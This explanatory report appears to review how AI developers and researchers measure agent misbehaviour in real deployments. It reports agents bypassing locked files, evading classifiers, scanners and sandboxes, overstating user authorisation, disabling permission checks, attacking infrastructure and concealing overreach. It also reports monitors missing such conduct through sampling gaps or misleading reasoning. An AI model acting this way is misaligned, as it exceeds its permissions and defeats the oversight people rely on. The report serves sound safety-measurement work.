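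Replaying old conversations works only if the developer guesses correctly where the failure will happen and has old conversations of that kind. Replaying employees' coding work could show that GPT-5.6 Sol was too persistent, but it couldn't have shown how often the model would attack Hugging Face, because ordinary coding sessions contain little that resembles the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for dangers like this.

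### Forecasting without private logs

Outside researchers can't see a company's conversations with its users. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would behave better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

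That is good enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to choose reliably between two similar models. It is still surprisingly good given that the conversations were two or three years out of date and two-thirds of them had at most two user messages.

The results are much worse for work that resembles what agents do. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identified six categories as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work. By one measure, errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, which any researcher with paid access could do. However, they couldn't check the other companies' real rates, and they used an OpenAI model for the grading.

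Researchers have begun to replay real coding-agent sessions that developers have made public. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 Claude Code sessions from the SWE-Chat collection partway through. A second model then simulated the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges and steered each session towards a chosen temptation, such as a locked file that the agent needs to edit.

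Lim and Neo measured realism by comparing each continued session with a set of other real sessions. The continued sessions won 42% of these comparisons and the sessions they came from won 43%, so the added part barely reduced realism. Scenarios invented from scratch won 29%. The tested models voiced a possible suspicion of being tested in only 5 of 900 runs. These figures are encouraging, but the realism test used just ten source sessions, and the judge was a small model that may miss signs a stronger one would notice. None of the tested agents was a Claude model, so each took over a history written by a different model.

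The three tested models got around the lock on the file in 87 to 94% of runs. A file could be locked by accident, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing locked files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs. Like other adversarial tests, this one can compare models but can't show on its own how often they would do this in production.

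LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa, also replays real agent sessions. According to Lim and Neo, it adds only one request to test the model's alignment, so it can't reveal behaviour that develops over several exchanges. When *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays a session with a new agent, a simulated user adapts the recorded user's messages, because they may no longer make sense if the new agent takes a different path from the old one. It mainly compares how well agents do real work, not how safely they do it.

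| Method | Starting point | What happens next | What it can estimate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Deployment simulation, chat | Private conversations | One new reply | Rates in production |
| Deployment simulation, agents | Private coding sessions | One new turn with simulated tools | Differences between two models |
| WildChat | Public conversations | One new reply | Rough rates in chat |
| LURE | Real agent sessions | One added request | The response to that request |
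| Continuation audits | Public coding sessions | Up to three steered exchanges | Behaviour in a chosen situation |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | Public coding sessions | A replay with a simulated user | How well agents do real tasks |

Outsiders with access to a model can use the public collections without the developer's permission, but they can't check how accurate their forecasts were because the real rates are in the developer's private logs. The WildChat error figures exist only because OpenAI compared the forecasts with the real rates itself.

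## What is known about agents already working in production?

Much of what the public knows about agents in production comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish counts from their own logs. In their figures, most agent work is short and easy to undo, and monitors rarely find serious misbehaviour. But the counts leave out some of the riskiest work, and each company chooses its own units.

### How long agents work unattended

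Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but through the API it sees only separate tool calls and can't reliably join them into sessions.

The median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent started work to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users brought different work.

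The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were learning to trust the agent with more, and that existing models could already handle more independence than users gave them. If so, agents in production can become more autonomous even when developers have no new model to test.

These figures cover only interactive sessions, not automated jobs. They are also ten months old, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described models whose work may continue for hours, days or weeks. Elapsed time is a rough measure, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

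### How often people approve automatically

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking each action and start watching the work as a whole.

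That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more confident, or had harder projects, from the start. An interruption isn't necessarily a safety check either. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing context or a correction. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic collected these figures before it made auto mode the default, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably higher now.

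*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate among users who still get prompts, close to Anthropic's 97%.

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 12% of its stops were requests for missing credentials or access. This figure doesn't measure how often the agent looked for a missing credential instead of asking for it.

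### What share of actions can't be undone

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of tool calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on those of minimal complexity.

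A small share of actions can still affect many tasks. If an agent makes 100 tool calls per task and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of its tasks will include at least one irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, though, and most are presumably what the user wanted, so the 0.8% measures exposure rather than harm.

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so the figures depend on Claude's classifications. When Anthropic checked these by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures for involvement are upper bounds. However, a customer might review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and several of the riskiest groups of tool calls looked like security tests.

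Reversibility is especially hard to judge from a single tool call, because it depends on things outside the call, such as whether a backup exists. The deletion at DataTalks.Club turned out to be reversible only because Amazon had a backup that the customer couldn't see. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the sample, and changes to code are easier to undo than a payment or a change to a medical record.

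### How often monitors find serious misbehaviour

Both companies automatically monitor their employees' use of agents. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic also describes cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of each model's monitored completions, and found no sign that either model was pursuing a goal of its own.

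A completion is one response from the model, and a task can require hundreds. If a task takes 200 completions and each carries a 0.01% chance of such behaviour, about 2% of tasks will include it. The true share could be far lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and several incidents may occur in one task. The 0.01% figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's simulated rate of 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI counted whole tasks and defined serious misbehaviour differently.

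Anthropic's monitors also covered only some of the traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's own report. One monitor checked every completion with written reasoning from common agent software, but only 5% of another group of completions that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor checked 25% of the more consequential tool calls from common coding agents.

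Random sampling doesn't bias an estimated rate, but it can easily miss single events. If a monitor reads a random 25% of tool calls, it has a 75% chance of missing a harmful act that takes one call. If the act takes ten calls, the monitor has about a 94% chance of reading at least one of them.

The monitor may also fail to flag misconduct in what it reads. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 security incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A count that relies on such a monitor will tend to miss cases in which a model has wrongly reasoned that its conduct is acceptable.

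The largest gap was in what the companies chose to monitor. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored a significant majority of its internal coding-agent use, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had similarly left gaps in its coverage of evaluations. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and coverage was weakest for tests run by outside partners. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal agent use. OpenAI now monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, including by customers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That could eventually produce rates for customers' agents as well as employees'.

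Outside researchers depend largely on what AI companies disclose. Of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Of those 24, 21 were from Anthropic's system cards and three were from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will have more cases, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents behave worse.

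In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to hide this, and in five the deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or didn't report.

METR also had closer access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents they use internally. METR received two of the four companies' cases in the catalogue anonymously through this assessment.

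### How much the production set-up changes behaviour

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company found that this tendency could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes these experiments as preliminary. One passage names the ChatGPT harness and another names the Codex harness, whose instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. The experiments compared the harness instructions with the lighter, more generic ones that OpenAI uses when it evaluates research models.

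OpenAI reports the ratio without the two rates behind it. If the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, a company running 10,000 agents would still expect about 50 to attack something, and in July one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than the average. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, the result doesn't show which mattered. OpenAI designed and ran the evaluation itself, after it knew what had gone wrong.

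Even so, an effect anywhere near that size means a test with bare research instructions can greatly overstate how much the same model will misbehave in ChatGPT or Codex. The protection may not extend to agents that customers build through the API with a different harness and instructions. Some ExploitGym agents also had more time to reason than production users can give the model, and more reasoning was associated with more participation in the message board.

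Anthropic asked a related question about its own incidents. It replayed three of them through Claude Code's auto mode and through its offline monitor.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the model did after a denial | Would the offline monitor have flagged the incident? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar and was denied again | Probably not |
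| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally dropped the attack on the real company | Yes |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

These percentages don't measure the chance of preventing harm, because one permitted action can be enough to do damage and one denial can end an attack if the model gives up. The replay also includes later actions that the model might never have reached if an earlier one had been denied. Anthropic restarted the models from some of the denials to see what they would do, but only in limited testing.

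Claude Code also asks the user for approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If denials were random, a session would reach that limit after about 7 actions by Mythos 5, about 11 by Opus 4.7 and nearly 300 by the research model. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to be able to carry out such an attack without the user's knowledge. But a user who is asked can still approve the action, as most of the paid testers did when they faced a dangerous command.

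The 7% result probably occurred because the research model's session looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the reviewer not to block intended activity in such exercises. A reviewer that knows the purpose of the work can avoid needless interruptions, but it can also excuse an attack that resembles the permitted work.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests in its products, would have stopped all three sessions almost immediately because the prompt openly described an offensive exercise. That is good evidence that customers would struggle to repeat these runs, but weak evidence about how the classifiers would handle an ordinary coding agent that starts with an innocent request and later misuses a password.

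OpenAI ran a similar replay and found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. Both companies chose the sessions, ran their own safeguards and knew the outcome in advance. A stronger test would use new incidents chosen by outside researchers.

### What production adds that tests lack

OpenAI learned about some of these differences from limited internal use of a model built to work for very long periods. Employees' use exposed failures that the company's usual evaluations had missed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. Its safeguards also judged one action at a time, so the model could combine steps that each looked acceptable into something nobody would have approved. In one case, the model got a credential past a scanner meant to block it, and openly explained that it was trying to evade the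 scanner.

In real work, instructions also come from several sources and can conflict. OpenAI asked the long-running model to work on a public contest for training small language models quickly, and to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its work. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it. An evaluation with one clear set of instructions would not have created this conflict, and on a simulated internet there would have been no other contestants to see the method.

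Agents in production also face attackers. In OpenAI's automated prompt-injection tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At that rate, an agent would follow about two of every 1,000 such attempts. The harm would depend on which credentials the agent held.

Finally, the product keeps changing after the test. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by the end of the month it had added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that use the same model. An agent that runs all day encounters different situations from one that fixes a bug and stops, so a rate measured in Codex may not apply to it. OpenAI also cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched.

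### Widening access in stages

A company can give an agent access gradually and watch what it does at each stage. An online shop might begin by letting its agent read orders but change nothing. Next, the agent could propose changes that the system records without carrying out, so staff can compare them with their own decisions. The shop could then let the agent edit a few products, with a tested backup, before letting it edit the whole catalogue.

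Each stage gives evidence only about the actions it permits. A month of read-only work can show whether the agent searches for passwords, but not whether it would delete orders if it could. A trial run, in which the agent's changes never take effect, shows which deletions it would attempt, but the agent may notice this and conclude that it is in a test. The length of each stage also matters because, by the rule of three, even 300 independent tasks without a failure leave a possible failure rate of up to 1%. That bound no longer holds once the shop gives the agent different work.

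OpenAI reports that it gave its long-running model to a limited group of employees, paused access after the failures, and turned those failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the problem sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

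OpenAI rated every action the safeguards had missed as low severity. One was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. Its low rating therefore seems to be partly due to luck.

OpenAI required certain alignment evaluations before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, and restricted that use at first before letting employees use the model widely as a coding agent. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The institute concludes that companies should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.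 It sees NIST's recent work on monitoring deployed AI as a move in the same direction.

Anthropic's guidance for outside organisations that test its models also makes internet access depend on oversight. Security tests should have no internet connection by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs one, Anthropic will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

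None of these accounts measures how much staging itself reduces harm. OpenAI changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so its later success can't be credited to any one of them. OpenAI also says that doing better on evaluations built from real failures led to safer behaviour in production, but it gives no figures.

Improvement on such evaluations may not extend far beyond them. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that misbehaviour in a test modelled on ExploitGym fell from 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra, but fell only two- to threefold in realistic work environments. In the simulated Codex sessions, severity-3 flags halved while milder ones stayed almost as common. The post concludes that OpenAI is fixing individual symptoms. OpenAI could also have produced this pattern by addressing the most harmful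 behaviour first, and the fall in severity-3 flags suggests that some of the improvement reached ordinary coding work.

A company could measure the effect of granting permissions in stages by randomly assigning similar teams to receive a new agent's full permissions either at once or in steps, with the same model and monitoring for both groups. It would have to count serious failures over the whole period, including after the staged group received full access, because an agent with fewer permissions has fewer ways to do harm. If staging halved a failure rate of 0.1%, the company would need about 47,000 independent tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
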